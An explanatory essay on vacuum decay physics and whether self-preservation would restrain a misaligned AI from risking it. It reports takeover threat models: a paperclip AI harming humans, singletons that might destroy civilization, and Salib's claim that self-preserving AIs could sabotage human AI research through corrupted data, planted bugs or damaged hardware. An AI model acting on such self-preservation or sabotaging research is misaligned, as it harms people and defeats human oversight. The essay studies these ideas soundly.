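# Vacuum decay and whether self-preservation would keep a misaligned AI careful

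## What vacuum decay is and why it might restrain an AI

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical event in which empty space changes to a state of lower energy. The change would start at a single point and spread outward at nearly the speed of light, and atoms could not exist in the region it had passed through. Nobody has observed one, and the laws of physics may not permit it. Vacuum decay comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because, unlike most of the catastrophes that writers on AI worry about, it would destroy the AI that set it off as well as humanity. Some people conclude that even an AI with no regard for humans would be careful not to cause it.

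### Empty space and its lowest state

In quantum physics, every particle is a ripple in a field that fills all of space. An electron, for example, is a ripple in the electron field. In empty space, each field sits at its resting value, a condition physicists call the vacuum state. Most fields rest at zero, but the Higgs field rests at a value above zero, and the masses of electrons, quarks and other particles depend on that value. In 2012, experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider confirmed that the Higgs field exists by producing a ripple in it, the Higgs boson.

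Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the Higgs field to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If someone pushes the boulder up the slope and lets go, it rolls back. But there may be a deeper valley on the other side of the hill. If there is, empty space is currently metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances but is not in its lowest-energy state. Physicists also call a metastable vacuum a "false vacuum" and the lower-energy state the "true vacuum".

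A real boulder would stay in the upper valley forever unless something carried it over the hill. A quantum particle or field, however, has a small chance of getting past a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. This is called tunnelling, and its probability falls very steeply as the barrier gets higher and wider. *False vacuum decay* (Devoto et al., 2022) explains that when a field tunnels, space changes in one small region first, rather than everywhere at once. This region, called the bubble, then expands into the old vacuum around it.

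The idea dates from 1974, when T. D. Lee and G. C. Wick suggested that the Higgs field might have two valleys of slightly different depth. That year Igor Kobzarev, Lev Okun and Mikhail Voloshin worked out what this would mean for a universe in the upper one. Curtis Callan and Sidney Coleman developed the theory further in 1977 and coined the name "false vacuum". Okun recalled in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* that when he told the physicist Andrei Sakharov about the bubble, Sakharov replied, "Such theoretical work should be forbidden".

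### Why a large bubble grows

A fizzy drink illustrates the mechanism of vacuum decay. Once the bottle is open, the carbon dioxide would have less energy as a gas than in solution, but it does not all come out at once because every bubble needs a surface, and forming one takes energy. A tiny bubble has so much surface for the gas it holds that it dissolves again, while a larger one holds enough gas to make up for the energy of its surface and grows. *Gravitational Waves from Cosmological Phase Transitions* (2022) makes the same comparison with a superheated liquid, in which vapour bubbles below a threshold radius shrink and disappear.

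For the vacuum, two quantities decide the matter. One is the energy in each unit of area of the bubble's wall, written σ. The other is the energy that each unit of volume gives up when it passes from the false vacuum to the true one, written ε. Czarnecki and Khanna (2025), in *False-vacuum decay and flaws in Frampton's model of the origin of life*, give the energy of a stationary bubble of radius R as

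E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

The first term is the energy needed to form the wall, and the second is the energy released by the interior. The wall energy grows with the square of the radius and the released energy with its cube, so the released energy must exceed the wall energy once the bubble is large enough. For example, if σ and ε are both 1, a bubble of radius 1 needs 12.6 units of energy for its wall and releases 4.2, so its net energy is 8.4. The net energy peaks at 16.8 at radius 2, falls to zero at radius 3, and reaches −67 at radius 4. In general, the peak is at the critical radius, R = 2σ/ε. A smaller bubble lowers its energy by shrinking and a larger one by growing, with no upper limit on its size in the formula.

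A bubble can tunnel through the energy barrier. Since tunnelling cannot create energy, the bubble has to appear at radius 3σ/ε, where the energy needed for its wall equals the energy released inside it, and it expands from there. The decay rate is proportional to e⁻ᴮ, where B is roughly σ⁴/(ħcε³), ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Doubling σ multiplies B by sixteen, and because the rate depends exponentially on B, even a modest increase in σ can turn a short wait into one far longer than the age of the universe.

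These formulas assume a wall that is thin compared with the bubble. The Higgs field needs a harder calculation, as Devoto and colleagues explain, partly because the deeper valley appears only after physicists add quantum corrections to the basic theory, but the competition between wall and interior remains. Kong (2026), in *Did Chinese scientists simulate what could be the ‘end of the universe’?*, reported that a team at Tsinghua University said it had recreated the core mechanism of vacuum decay in a laboratory simulator. Such a device only mimics a false vacuum and does not involve the vacuum of the surrounding universe.

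Once a bubble in the real vacuum passed the critical size, its wall would soon move at almost the speed of light, so light from the event would reach an observer barely ahead of the wall. Inside the bubble, the Higgs field would have a higher value, electrons and other particles would be much heavier, and the balance of forces that holds atoms together would fail.

Physicists don't know whether the actual vacuum is metastable. The Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces, can give either answer, and *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) traces the difference to how physicists determine the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Many experts also doubt that the theory holds at the relevant energies. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) surveyed experts, and 14 of the 20 explanations they gave accepted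 that the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum but added that the model is probably wrong or due for revision. If the vacuum is metastable, it is extremely long-lived. Scientific American cites a 2017 calculation that put the chance of a bubble having reached Earth by now at one in 10⁶⁰⁶, and a 2024 calculation that lowered it to about one in 10⁸⁶⁸. Decay by chance is therefore not a practical worry, but experts disagree about whether someone could trigger it.

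### Misaligned AIs and singletons

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with or omit what humans want. In the usual example, as the legal scholar Salib tells it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), a factory owner asks a powerful AI to make as many paper clips as possible and takes a nap. He wakes to find that the AI has hollowed out the planet for metal and is ready to extract the iron from his blood. The AI has done what its goal required, and that goal included nothing about the owner.

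The story relies on two ideas. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of ability can go together with any goal, so a very capable AI need not have decent aims. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a few intermediate aims, including self-preservation, help with almost every final goal. An AI that makes paper clips may not value its own existence, but it can't make more paper clips once someone unplugs it. Words such as "want" and "fear" are shorthand here. Salib applies them to AIs that can carry out complex plans because, he argues, such systems will act as if they had these states. He takes no position on whether they really do.

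The restraint argument often features an AI that has already won any contest for power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this situation a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of agents with separate goals, as a liberal democracy does.

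Most of the harm that a misaligned AI could do to humans would not affect the AI itself. For example, an engineered virus could kill people without damaging the AI's computers, and the AI could keep running if it had a way to power and repair them without humans. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI and reasoning, states that a singleton may obliterate civilization upon coming to power. Self-preservation would not deter an AI in such cases and may even give it a reason to kill people, since they could otherwise switch it off. Vacuum decay, however, would destroy the AI's computers as well.

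### The restraint argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI wants to stay in existence, either for its own sake or because it needs to exist in order to reach its goals.
2. Vacuum decay would destroy the AI.
3. The AI knows this, and knows which of its actions might cause decay.
4. The AI acts as one agent, so that no part of it and no rival does what the whole would refuse to do.
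5. Therefore the AI will not risk vacuum decay.

Before step 1, the argument also assumes that the AI could cause decay and has some reason to do things that might cause it, since restraint matters only in that case. Any of these points can be false even if the others are true.

| Part of the argument | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| The assumption that there is a danger to avoid | Whether an AI could trigger vacuum decay, and what it could gain by trying |
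| Step 1, the wish to survive | Which goals make vacuum decay a loss to the AI; Short planning horizons |
| Step 2, the AI's destruction | How completely the AI would share the fate of everything else |
| Step 3, knowledge of the danger | Mistaken estimates of the risk |
| Step 4, a single agent | Subagents and rivals inside one AI system |
| Step 5, the move from wanting to survive to taking no risk | How much risk a self-preserving AI would accept |

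A question on an online forum about AI argues that even an unaligned AI would treat vacuum decay as a risk to itself, since decay would destroy it too. The questioner also raises two doubts about this argument. The question asks readers to assume the worst about physics: someone can create vacuum decay, neither life nor computation can exist inside the bubble, and nothing can outrun it. The AI knows none of this at the start, and the questioner asks what qualities it would need to discover the danger.

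The danger of vacuum decay might fail to restrain an AI for two reasons. First, an AI that does not care about its own existence will not care about this danger either. Second, scientists generally prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same observations, and an AI may do the same. If it adopts a simple theory that fits everything observable but wrongly rules out vacuum decay, it would run a fatal experiment without knowing it was dangerous.

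One reply on the forum called this unlikely because an AI able to perform such an experiment would surely know of the possibility. The questioner agreed that the scenario was very unlikely, but argued that a theory might account for all the conditions in particle accelerators, black holes and supernovae and still fail in conditions that only an AI had ever produced. The questioner could think of no way to make the AI cautious enough except to force it to reject every theory of physics in which decay is impossible.

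### Salib's parallel argument about self-improvement

Salib makes the same kind of argument about a different danger. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe assume that an AI able to improve itself will do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib objects that a more capable AI threatens the AI that built it for the same reasons it threatens humans. He imagines the paper-clip AI building a stronger system to collect the world's steel. The new system starts to take apart the hardware its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to stop it, the new system destroys the maker.

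Giving the newer AI the same goal does not remove the danger. If each AI's goal counts only the paper clips that it makes itself, the two will compete for the same metal, and the newer one is stronger. The first AI may also have picked up a goal in training that differs slightly from the one its designers rewarded, such as bending metal into clip shapes. A successor trained on the same reward might come to value casting clips instead. The successor would be an improvement by the designers' reward but a disaster for the AI that values bending.

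Salib's conclusion, that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely" even once it becomes possible, depends on three conditions:

1. Certain AIs would, in principle, have reason to fear self-improvement.
2. Such AIs are more likely to emerge than AIs that would not fear it.
3. AIs that fear self-improvement are likely to be able to resist it collectively.

The stories about steel and casting support the first condition. For the second, Salib ranks three abilities by difficulty. Recognising the danger of a misaligned successor is the easiest, improving an AI is harder, and ensuring that the improved AI keeps its maker's goals is the hardest. If abilities arrive roughly in that order, an AI will understand the risk before it can take it. The third condition concerns arms races, in which one AI's refusal achieves little if another goes ahead. Salib thinks that AIs could cooperate better than human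 laboratories, for instance by letting one another read their code, and that the first AI able to improve itself may have no rivals to coordinate with.

His first condition corresponds to steps 1 and 2 of the restraint argument, his second to step 3, and his third to step 4. But the danger he describes has a remedy. An AI that learned how to give a successor its own goals could improve itself as far as it liked, so he predicts a pause, which might be long. An AI wary of vacuum decay would be in a similar position only if it could establish beyond doubt that a given experiment was safe.

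An AI that is cautious in this way may still act against humans. Salib expects that AIs afraid of stronger AIs might also stop humans from building them, by corrupting research data, planting bugs in code or damaging hardware. Similarly, the forum questioner noted that an AI that fears vacuum decay has a reason to prevent everyone else in the universe from causing it. The questioner suspected that an aligned AI might be more dangerous than a misaligned one in this one respect, because its regard for others could limit what it was willing to do to prevent decay.

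## Whether an AI could trigger vacuum decay, and what it could gain by trying

An AI could cause vacuum decay only if empty space has a lower-energy state to decay into and some technology can trigger the transition. Physicists know a fair amount about both conditions for the Higgs field, but very little about them for any other kind of vacuum decay.

### Whether there is a deeper valley

Whether an AI could trigger vacuum decay depends on the Higgs self-coupling, λ, which sets how strongly the Higgs field acts on itself. Where the field is very strong, its energy per unit volume is roughly λh⁴/4, where h is the strength of the field, so if λ is negative, a strong enough field has less energy than the present vacuum. λ changes with the energy of the process, and the top quark lowers it as that energy rises. With today's measured values, as Howard Baer and Vernon Barger explain in *Top-Quark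 Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, λ becomes negative near 10¹⁰ GeV. A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is roughly the energy in the mass of one proton, and the Large Hadron Collider collides protons at about 14,000 GeV.

A heavier top quark lowers λ further. Baer and Barger calculate that the vacuum is stable below a top mass of 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV and metastable above it. According to Shaposhnikov (2026), in *The Higgs boson, naturalness, and the Universe*, a second valley that lies higher than ours is possible only within a range of about 0.0005 GeV.

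The measured top quark mass is so close to the border between stability and metastability that the result depends on which mass one uses. The pole mass is defined in theory, and physicists infer it mostly from how often collisions produce top quarks. The Monte Carlo mass is a setting in simulation programs, which experimenters adjust until the simulated debris matches the real debris. *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) cites a calculation for each. For the vacuum to be stable, a pole mass of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV would have to be 1.9 standard deviations lower, and a Monte Carlo mass of 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV would have to be 5.1 standard deviations lower. The second figure would suggest that metastability is nearly certain if the Monte Carlo mass could be used directly, but Shaposhnikov points out that converting it to the quantity used in the stability calculation adds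 an uncertainty of about 1 GeV. Including that uncertainty reduces the 5.1 standard deviations to about 1.4, and he concludes that nobody can yet say whether the vacuum is stable.

Better theory alone will not settle whether our vacuum is metastable. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) notes that theorists have already carried the main equations to the third order of correction, and that most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the measured values of the top mass and the strong coupling. *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM* (2025) also places those values just on the metastable side of the border, far from the region where decay would probably have happened already. An electron–positron collider could measure the top mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV by scanning the energies at which pairs of top quarks begin to appear, at only about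 345 GeV.

Decay by chance is already too rare to be a practical worry. A study covered in October 2026 by KultureGeek's *Une « bulle quantique » pourrait-elle détruire l'Univers ?* suggests that the surroundings of a quantum field in the early universe act like a constant observer and make tunnelling harder. The researchers, from Syracuse University and the University of Portsmouth, used a simplified model that leaves out changes in the rate of cosmic expansion, as РБК-Україна's *Всесвіт уникнув миттєвої загибелі* reported. They do not claim that the effect protects the vacuum today. Even if it did, it would only slow tunnelling, and a machine that pushed the field over the barrier would not need to tunnel.

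### What it takes to start a bubble

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, begins with a simpler problem than particle collisions. Suppose someone could give the Higgs field any shape at all. Which shapes would grow into a bubble, and which would fade away? He considers a ball of strong field with height h₀ at its centre and radius r₀, and finds two conditions for growth:

1. The height h₀ must exceed h_top, the field strength at the top of the barrier, which is about 10¹⁰ GeV.
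2. The ball must be wide enough that h₀r₀√|λ| is at least about 1. In a narrower ball the field changes so steeply from centre to edge that it flattens itself out again.

The second condition is another form of the balance between wall and interior. Together the two conditions give a minimum energy of roughly 4πh_top/√|λ|. Strumia solved the field equation on a computer and found a minimum of about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight by one metre.

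The difficulty is the number of particles required. A ball of radius r₀ consists of ripples about as long as r₀, and in the units physicists use, each quantum of such a ripple carries energy 1/r₀. Dividing the total energy by the energy of one quantum gives N ≈ 4π/|λ|. The magnitude of λ is about 0.01, so N is about 1,000. Strumia varied the energy of the quanta and never got the number much below that. Triggering vacuum decay would therefore take about 1,000 Higgs bosons, each with roughly 10⁹ GeV, overlapping at one moment in a region billions of times narrower than a proton.

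A collision between two particles could in principle supply all the energy needed to trigger vacuum decay, but it would almost never produce the required state of a thousand overlapping quanta. Those quanta behave like a classical wave, and the quantum overlap between such a wave and a state with almost no particles in it is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10⁴³⁴. Triggering decay this way is therefore about as unlikely as spontaneous decay.

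The physicist Mikhail Voloshin found that more collision energy helps only partly in the thin-wall case, where the two valleys have nearly the same depth. As the energy increases, the exponent suppressing decay falls to 16% of its original value at best and then rises again. The Higgs field is not a thin-wall case, and Strumia argues that even this reduction disappears there, because any gain in tunnelling is cancelled by the difficulty of converting the particles' energy into a ball of field. He assumed simple shapes for the ball and grants that they cannot capture the full problem. An earlier numerical study by Kuznetsov and Tinyakov, in a related theory, also found that almost all of the suppression remained.

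He also addresses "Higgsplosion", a proposal that the probability of a collision producing N Higgs bosons might become large when N is large enough. The estimated probability becomes large only at around N = 4π/λ, where the approximation behind it breaks down. A later calculation with a better method found that the probability stays exponentially small.

Heating fails too, because although a fireball of many colliding particles supplies energy, the hot particles also give the Higgs field extra mass, which raises the barrier to decay. Natural collisions have not tested the recipe either, since Strumia estimates that 1,000 cosmic rays have never collided together at the necessary energy.

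### Building the state on purpose

The exponential suppression applies when the quanta come together by chance. If a machine delivered the thousand quanta in the right arrangement, decay would follow by ordinary classical motion, without tunnelling. Strumia simulated a spherical wave of Higgs bosons converging on a point. A slightly too weak wave formed a ball well above the barrier that then dissolved, while a slightly stronger one started a bubble. Lower-energy bosons also work, but the number needed rises steeply, to around 10²¹ at 1,000 GeV each, and bosons that slow would decay before they arrived.

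Strumia's first idea for making such a wave is a ring of colliders around a common centre that smash together muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. Each collider would produce Higgs bosons already moving towards the middle. At 10⁹ GeV a Higgs boson travels about 0.37 thousandths of a millimetre before it decays, so the colliders would have to sit closer than that to the centre. Muons also turn into a Higgs boson so rarely that the scheme would need far more than 1,000 of them. *Destroying the universe*, a July 2026 post that estimates the odds of triggering decay, points out that each collision makes a Higgs boson at one spot, heading in one direction, whereas the wave requires every boson to spread evenly over a whole sphere. The post predicts that adding collisions to compensate would fill the centre with debris and spoil the wave.

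In a 2026 revision, which he says he prepared with help from the AI models Claude and ChatGPT, Strumia explores another method that needs no Higgs beams. At least four streams of electrons cross continuously at one point. The electrons are all right-handed, meaning that their spin points along their motion, which limits the unwanted effects of ordinary beams. Their combined hypercharge, a relative of electric charge, creates a field strong enough to pull pairs of Higgs particles and antiparticles out of the vacuum. The antiparticles escape and the particles stay trapped. Each trapped particle makes the next more likely, as in a laser, so their number grows exponentially.

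In his simulation the outcome depended on the strength of the source, Z. At Z = 90 the cloud of Higgs particles grew and then levelled off. At Z = 100 it produced a bubble that expanded at the speed of light. Producing the bubble took about 20 million electrons at about 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV each. That is about 160 million joules in total, or 44 kilowatt-hours, less than a large electric car's battery holds.

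*Destroying the universe* gives the length of a straight accelerator for the muon scheme as about 25 times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. If that accelerator reaches 10⁹ GeV, the electrons would need one fifty times longer at the same rate of acceleration, which is more than three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The streams would then have to meet within about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ metres. Strumia chose favourable settings, left out several effects and found the result sensitive to modest changes in the numbers, so he asks for a full calculation before concluding that the method works. If it does, the project would be on the scale of a solar system rather than a galaxy.

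### The dispute over tiny black holes

Bubbles in a fizzy drink form mostly on the sides of the bottle, because the glass reduces the energy needed to form their surface. A tiny black hole might similarly make it easier for a bubble to form in the vacuum. *Destroying the universe* cites papers on both sides. Burda and colleagues argued in 2015 that tiny black holes strongly destabilise the vacuum, and Gregory reviewed the case for this in 2024. Shkerin and Sibiryakov in 2021, Strumia in 2022, and Geller and Telem in 2026 argued that decay near a black hole remains exponentially slow.

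Small black holes are hot, and they get hotter as they shrink. Strumia therefore treats a black hole much like the hot early universe, where heat supplied energy but also raised the barrier. The July 2026 post gives 80% to the view that decay stays slow, though its author claims no expertise in this dispute. Nobody has confirmed a sighting of an evaporating black hole, but one could settle the matter, because it would show that a black hole can shrink through the sizes at which it should be most dangerous without destroying the universe.

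An AI that wanted such a black hole would have to make it, perhaps by colliding two particles at the Planck energy of about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes as important as the other forces. With existing methods, an accelerator for that energy would be nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Much stronger electric fields could shorten it, if anyone can produce them. It is also unclear whether collisions at just that energy would make the right kind of black hole.

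### How likely experts think it is

For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Jordan Stone and three colleagues identified 105 researchers with suitable expertise and received 20 replies. Of those who replied, 85% had published on vacuum decay. On average, respondents put the probability that the vacuum is metastable at 45.6%. They also estimated the probability that, if it is metastable, "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce decay, on purpose or by accident. The printed mean for that estimate was 18.8%.

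Hardly anyone held either of these average views. On metastability, seven people answered between 70% and 95%, seven answered 10% or less, and six chose 50%, often to signal that nobody can know. On triggering, 11 of the 20 answered 0%, five answered between 90% and 100%, one said 10% and another said 50%. Given these counts, the printed mean for triggering is too low. Five answers of at least 90%, plus the 10% and the 50%, total at least 510, so the mean across 20 people would be at least 25.5% even if everyone else said zero.

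Four of the respondents who answered 0% argued that if anything could induce decay, something in the universe's long history would already have done so. Strumia's analysis weakens that argument for engineered states, since 1,000 ultra-energetic quanta would not have come together in step naturally. The five respondents with the highest estimates argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow, and mentioned accelerators as large as the Sun and artificial black holes. Strumia's analysis also counts against their argument, because the limits he finds on how tightly colliding particles can be packed come from quantum mechanics, so better engineering cannot remove them.

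Stone and colleagues suspect that some respondents gave low answers, perhaps unconsciously, because they feared journalists would turn the results into a scare about existing colliders. Someone who thinks a technology could cause decay only rarely could also fairly answer 0% to a question about causing it reliably, but even a rare accident would concern an AI that wants to survive.

The July 2026 post arrives at about 25% for a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy, and builds the figure from separate guesses.

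| Step in *Destroying the universe* | Probability |
|---|---|
| Measured values imply a metastable Higgs vacuum | 90% |
| The Standard Model holds well enough at high energies | 80% |
| So the Higgs vacuum is metastable | about 70% |
| If so, a civilisation could build the required Higgs state | 10% |
| If so, tiny black holes cause decay (20%) and a civilisation could make them (30%) | 6% |
| So a civilisation could trigger Higgs decay | about 10% |
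| Quantum gravity makes the vacuum metastable in some other way (80%) and a civilisation could trigger that decay (20%) | 16% |
| Either kind of decay | about 25% |

The largest contribution, the 20% for triggering, is also the least secure. String theory, one candidate for a quantum theory of gravity, predicts a vast number of possible vacua, nearly all of them metastable. On this and other grounds, the author thinks it likely that a vacuum with lower energy than ours exists. But the 20% is a forced guess on a subject that, as far as the author knows, nobody has studied in detail. The 10% for building a Higgs state rests on the muon scheme and leaves out the electron streams, so it would have to rise if a full calculation confirmed that the streams would work. The author considers success very unlikely with the resources of the Earth or the solar system alone.

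An AI confined to the Earth could therefore do almost nothing that risks vacuum decay, so the argument that self-preservation would keep an AI careful matters mainly once the AI has spread far enough to build machines larger than planets.

### What an AI could gain

If nothing useful came close to triggering vacuum decay, an AI could avoid the risk without giving anything up. Apart from wanting destruction or wanting to threaten a rival with it, an AI's likely reasons for taking the risk are to get energy, learn physics, or do other work that happens to need extreme energies.

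The most direct gain would be energy. A bubble releases energy from all the space it takes over, whereas ordinary fuel runs out with the matter that contains it. Strumia asks whether someone could hold a bubble still and draw energy from it. Most particles would be extremely heavy inside the bubble, so particles that strike it from outside push its wall inward. A surrounding gas at exactly the right temperature could, in theory, balance the bubble's outward pressure.

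How well this would work depends on the depth of the lower valley, which is unknown. If the valley is as deep as the Planck scale allows, nobody could control the bubble. If it is about as deep as the barrier is high, Strumia calculates that the bubble could release up to 10²⁸ joules before its own gravity took over, at a radius of about 10⁻¹⁶ metres. The Sun gives out that much energy in about half a minute. Light crosses that radius in less than 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the controls would have to react at least that fast. Beyond that radius, holding the bubble would take more energy than it had released, and closing it would take at least all the energy gained.

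Strumia finds one way the process could yield a net gain. Particles left inside the bubble could collapse into a small black hole, which would remain after the bubble closed. A black hole can turn the matter it swallows into radiation, whereas fusing hydrogen into helium releases less than 1% of the mass as energy. A black hole of 10¹¹ kilograms would emit about 10¹¹ watts, roughly the sunlight that falls on a ten-kilometre square in space near the Earth. He adds that the time-scales are dangerously short and that nobody has shown that control is possible. An AI able to build accelerators longer than the distance to the Sun could collect far more power from the Sun itself. The black hole would appeal mainly to an AI that had begun to run short of matter and wanted all the energy in it.

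Knowledge is a better reason to work at these energies, though an AI could safely learn most of what it would want to know about the vacuum. It could find out whether the Higgs vacuum is metastable by measuring the top quark at modest energies. Strumia thinks it could also learn the depth of the lower valley, without ever making a bubble, from collisions of a few particles at very high energy, which are safe for the reasons he gives. But the effects of quantum gravity probably become important only near the Planck energy, and an AI that wanted to test a theory of it directly might have to collide particles there. Those collisions might create tiny black holes, and no observation so far shows that they are harmless.

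An AI might also come close to triggering decay while doing something else. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* describes decay that begins at a collider. Strumia's results suggest that a collision of a few particles is unlikely to cause decay, but they show how an experiment with dense beams could. An AI might build up a cloud of Higgs particles just to study it. In Strumia's simulation, the cloud stayed harmless at Z = 90 but destroyed the vacuum at Z = 100. The bubble at Z = 100 appeared only after the cloud had settled into a steady pulsation much like the one at Z = 90.

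## How completely the AI would share the fate of everything else

Step 2 of the restraint argument is that vacuum decay would destroy the AI. If decay is possible, this is true for an AI on one planet or spread across one galaxy. It can be false for an AI with settlements billions of light-years apart, because the expansion of space limits how far a decay bubble can travel.

### Warning and defence

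An AI that set off vacuum decay at its own location would have no time to react, and its copies elsewhere would have little more. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues, 2015) points out that a bubble expanding at the speed of light arrives at the moment it becomes visible.

A wall moving slightly slower than light would give some warning. *The Signals of Doomsday I* (Sengupta, Stojkovic and Dai, 2025) considers a wall slowed by the gas, stars and planets in its path. It would emit Higgs bosons, which would decay into light and neutrinos that ran ahead of the wall. The warning time is about δD/c, where D is the distance to the bubble's starting point and δ is the fraction by which the wall's speed falls below the speed of light, c. Over 100 million light-years, a shortfall of one part in 100 million gives a year's warning, and one part in 10 billion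 gives less than four days.

A warning helps only if the AI can act on it. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, a forum post on dangers to spacefaring civilisations, lists vacuum decay among the hazards that may have no conceivable defence, except perhaps fleeing at nearly the speed of light until the expansion of space makes the separation permanent. Even at 99% of the speed of light, a ship that left a year ahead of the wall would be overtaken in about a century.

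Sengupta and colleagues also mention that a bubble might stop by itself. If friction continued for long enough, the thin layer around the wall could become so dense with energy that it broke up into small black holes, which might end the decay. This is speculation, since their own calculations stay well below that density, and an AI could not rely on it.

### Inside the bubble

*Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay* (Coleman and De Luccia, 1980) gives a strong reason to think that an AI hoping to rebuild itself under the new physics inside the bubble would not have time.

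The energy density of the present vacuum is close to zero, so a deeper valley has a negative one. Under general relativity, space with negative vacuum energy expands for a while and then contracts. If the interior were perfectly uniform, the contraction would be harmless. Its end point would be an artifact of the coordinates, like the North Pole, where the lines of longitude meet but nothing unusual happens to the ground. But the field in a real bubble oscillates slightly around the bottom of the new valley, and the oscillation grows as the space around it shrinks. Coleman and De Luccia found that it eventually grows large enough that the interior undergoes a real gravitational collapse.

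Coleman and De Luccia calculated that the new vacuum would collapse in "microseconds or less". For an energy difference at the scale of 1 GeV, the relevant length is 0.8 kilometres, which light crosses in about three microseconds. The time shrinks with the square of the energy scale, so at 10¹⁰ GeV, near the Higgs barrier, it would be about 10⁻²⁶ seconds. They remarked that one might have taken comfort from the idea that the new vacuum would in time sustain "some structures capable of knowing joy", but that their result had ruled this out.

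Coleman and De Luccia assumed a thin wall when they derived the collapse. They could not rule out special values of the energy difference at which the interior would not collapse, though they expected small disturbances such as stray matter to make it collapse even then. They also studied a bubble that forms in a vacuum of positive energy and has zero energy inside. Its interior is ordinary flat space and does not collapse.

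That second case matters more now than it did in 1980, because astronomers have since found that the expansion of space is accelerating, which suggests that the present vacuum has a small positive energy. Kashyap and colleagues set the case aside because decay to another vacuum of zero or positive energy would be extremely slow. Causing it deliberately looks no easier. The bubble could release at most the energy of the present vacuum, about half a billionth of a joule per cubic metre, so by the formula R = 2σ/ε its critical radius would be astronomically large unless its wall had almost no energy. The decays that an AI could plausibly trigger are therefore the ones whose interiors collapse.

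### From one planet to many galaxies

Other catastrophes become less dangerous to an AI as it spreads. The table compares four hazards, including strange matter, a hypothetical substance made of quarks that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. The third column assumes the AI's copies can run without supplies from Earth.

| Hazard | Humans on Earth | AI on Earth only | AI with copies off Earth | AI in other galaxies |
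|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Most or all die | Survives if it can power and repair its computers | Survives | Survives |
| Nuclear war | Many or most die | May lose much of its hardware and power | Survives | Survives |
| Strange matter or a black hole consuming the Earth | All die | Perishes | Survives | Survives |
| Vacuum decay | All die | Perishes | Perishes | Survives only where the bubble can never arrive |

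In the third row, an AI on Earth shares the fate of humans. It can escape by moving as far away as the Moon, since a black hole with the Earth's mass would pull on the Moon no harder than the Earth does. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, another forum post, lists strange matter among the hazards that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation, but strange matter would have to travel from world to world to do so. In the comments, one reader argues that backups in many places make any local damage temporary, while the post's author doubts that a civilisation could defend itself if aliens set off vacuum decay.

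Self-preservation therefore restrains an AI less as it spreads, and spreading is itself a good way for an AI to preserve itself. Vacuum decay remains the exception for a very long time. Strumia's electron streams would need accelerators longer than the distance to the Sun, so an AI able to build them would probably already have copies that could outlive the Earth. It would have little to fear from the first three hazards, but a vacuum decay bubble would still destroy every copy.

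### How far a bubble can travel

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so a light signal sent today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the event horizon. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives roughly the same distance, at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light now arriving from there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Less than 5% of observable galaxies lie inside the horizon.

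A bubble cannot expand faster than light, so the cosmic event horizon limits how far it can spread. Suppose an AI on Earth sends a probe at the speed of light to a distant galaxy, where the probe starts a bubble on arrival. Let the distance to the event horizon be 1. Once the probe has travelled a distance x, light leaving its position can travel only a further 1 − x. The bubble must travel x to reach Earth, so it never arrives if it starts more than halfway to the horizon.

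A slower probe uses up more of the available time. While a probe travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light covers the distance x, light covers x/v, so the remaining reach is 1 − x/v. Setting this equal to x gives the limit x = v/(1 + v).

| Probe speed, as a share of light speed | Farthest distance the probe can reach (billion light-years) | Distance beyond which its bubble never reaches home (billion light-years) |
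|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 14.9 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The formula assumes the probe keeps its speed relative to the galaxies it passes. If it coasted, it would gradually slow down relative to them, so it would need to keep its engine running or refuel.

Cosmic expansion also separates settlements that start much closer together. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its neighbours together in the Local Group, which is about 5 million light-years across, so copies of the AI inside it will always be within reach of each other's bubbles. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years the Local Group will lose contact with every other group of galaxies. From then on, a bubble in one group could not harm any other group.

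Kashyap and colleagues worked out how much this separation would help a civilisation threatened by bubbles that form at random. If one settlement lasts an average of L years, at least one of two fully separated settlements survives for an average of 1.5L years. The first loss comes after L/2 on average, since either may be hit, and the survivor can then expect another L years. For n settlements the average is L(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), so ten last 2.9 times as long as one, and a million only about 14 times as long. These figures assume that the settlements are already out of one another's reach. Real settlements would start together, so an early bubble would probably destroy them all.

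### Settlements at the frontier

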